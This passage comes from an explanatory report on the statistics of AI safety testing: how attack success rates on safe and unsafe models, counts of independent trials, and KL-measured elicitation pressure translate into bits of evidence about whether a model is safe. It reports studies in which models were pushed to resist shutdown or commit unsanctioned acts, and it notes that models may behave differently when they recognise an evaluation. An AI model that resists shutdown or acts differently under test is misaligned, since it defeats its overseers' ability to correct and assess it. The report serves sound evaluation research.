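| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 0.008% |
| 90% | 90% | 5 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 | 77% |

All three procedures in the top rows have the same success rate against unsafe models. Knowing that an attack succeeds 90% of the time is therefore little help in interpreting a failure, unless we also know the success rate against safe models.

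The developer would almost never obtain the second procedure's 2.92 bits of evidence, because a safe model would pass all five runs only about once in 13,000 evaluations. Averaged over all possible results, a single run on a safe model provides 2.54 bits with the first procedure and 0.018 with the second. This average is a KL divergence between the test results of safe and unsafe models, whereas the KL divergence that measures elicitation pressure is between one model's outputs before and after a push.

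The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. The evidence must then multiply the odds of safety by at least 100, which takes 6.6 bits. Three clean runs of the first procedure are enough. With a fixed set of prompts that elicit harm 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and half as often from a safe one, the developer would need 9,204 clean responses.

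Passive testing soon becomes impractical for rarer harms. If an unsafe model produces harmful responses less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, and a safe model does so half as often, even 100,000 clean responses can't double the odds that the tested model is safe. Kaur argues that developers should then look for a procedure that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply, or rely on other kinds of evidence, instead of adding prompts.

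A test that produces a harmful response can still be evidence that a model is safe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers from the unsafe model and between two and three from the safe one. Seeing only one is 2.8 bits of evidence that the model is the safe one.

Evaluators can easily overstate their evidence by miscounting trials. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Similar prompts in a benchmark also provide less evidence than independent ones.

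Kaur recommends measuring the success rate q₁ on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. This estimate may be misleading if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently. The other success rate, q₀, is even harder to measure because it requires a model that evaluators already have good reason to consider safe. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, the formula still gives a lower limit on the evidence.

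### When a pressure reading supports a safety claim

The same reasoning applies to pressure measured in KL. If a model doesn't misbehave under 10 bits of pressure, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same pressure makes safe and unsafe models misbehave, not on the number of bits alone. A pressure reading supports a safety claim only if safe and unsafe models would tend to give different readings.

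This also limits what a developer can conclude when a model does misbehave. If 20 bits of optimization make 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones misbehave, then misbehavior at that level provides only 0.08 bits of evidence that a model is unsafe. To interpret a KL measurement, evaluators would need to apply the same method to models deliberately made unsafe and to models they had reason to trust. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for KL.

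*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes why the pressure needed to elicit misalignment is hard to interpret. When researchers design a situation that makes a model resist shutdown, the model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a suitably designed situation could make it do almost anything. The two explanations imply different risks, but researchers can't distinguish them from a single measurement of the pressure needed.

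One paper recommends changing one condition at a time, such as whether the model is under threat, and measuring how the odds of misbehaviour change. Its experiments, with over 600,000 samples from 23 models, varied six factors that should matter to a model acting strategically, such as conflicting goals or human oversight, and six others, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. A high rate of misbehaviour in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model was pursuing a strategy.

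Searching for misbehaviour before making the comparison can also create a false difference. Suppose evaluators adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They would expect some decline even if the threat had no effect, because they selected the original scenario for its unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios because the behaviour was rare at first. To reduce this bias, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. Evaluators comparing pressure readings could similarly choose how to apply pressure using one set of models and prompts, then measure its effect on another.
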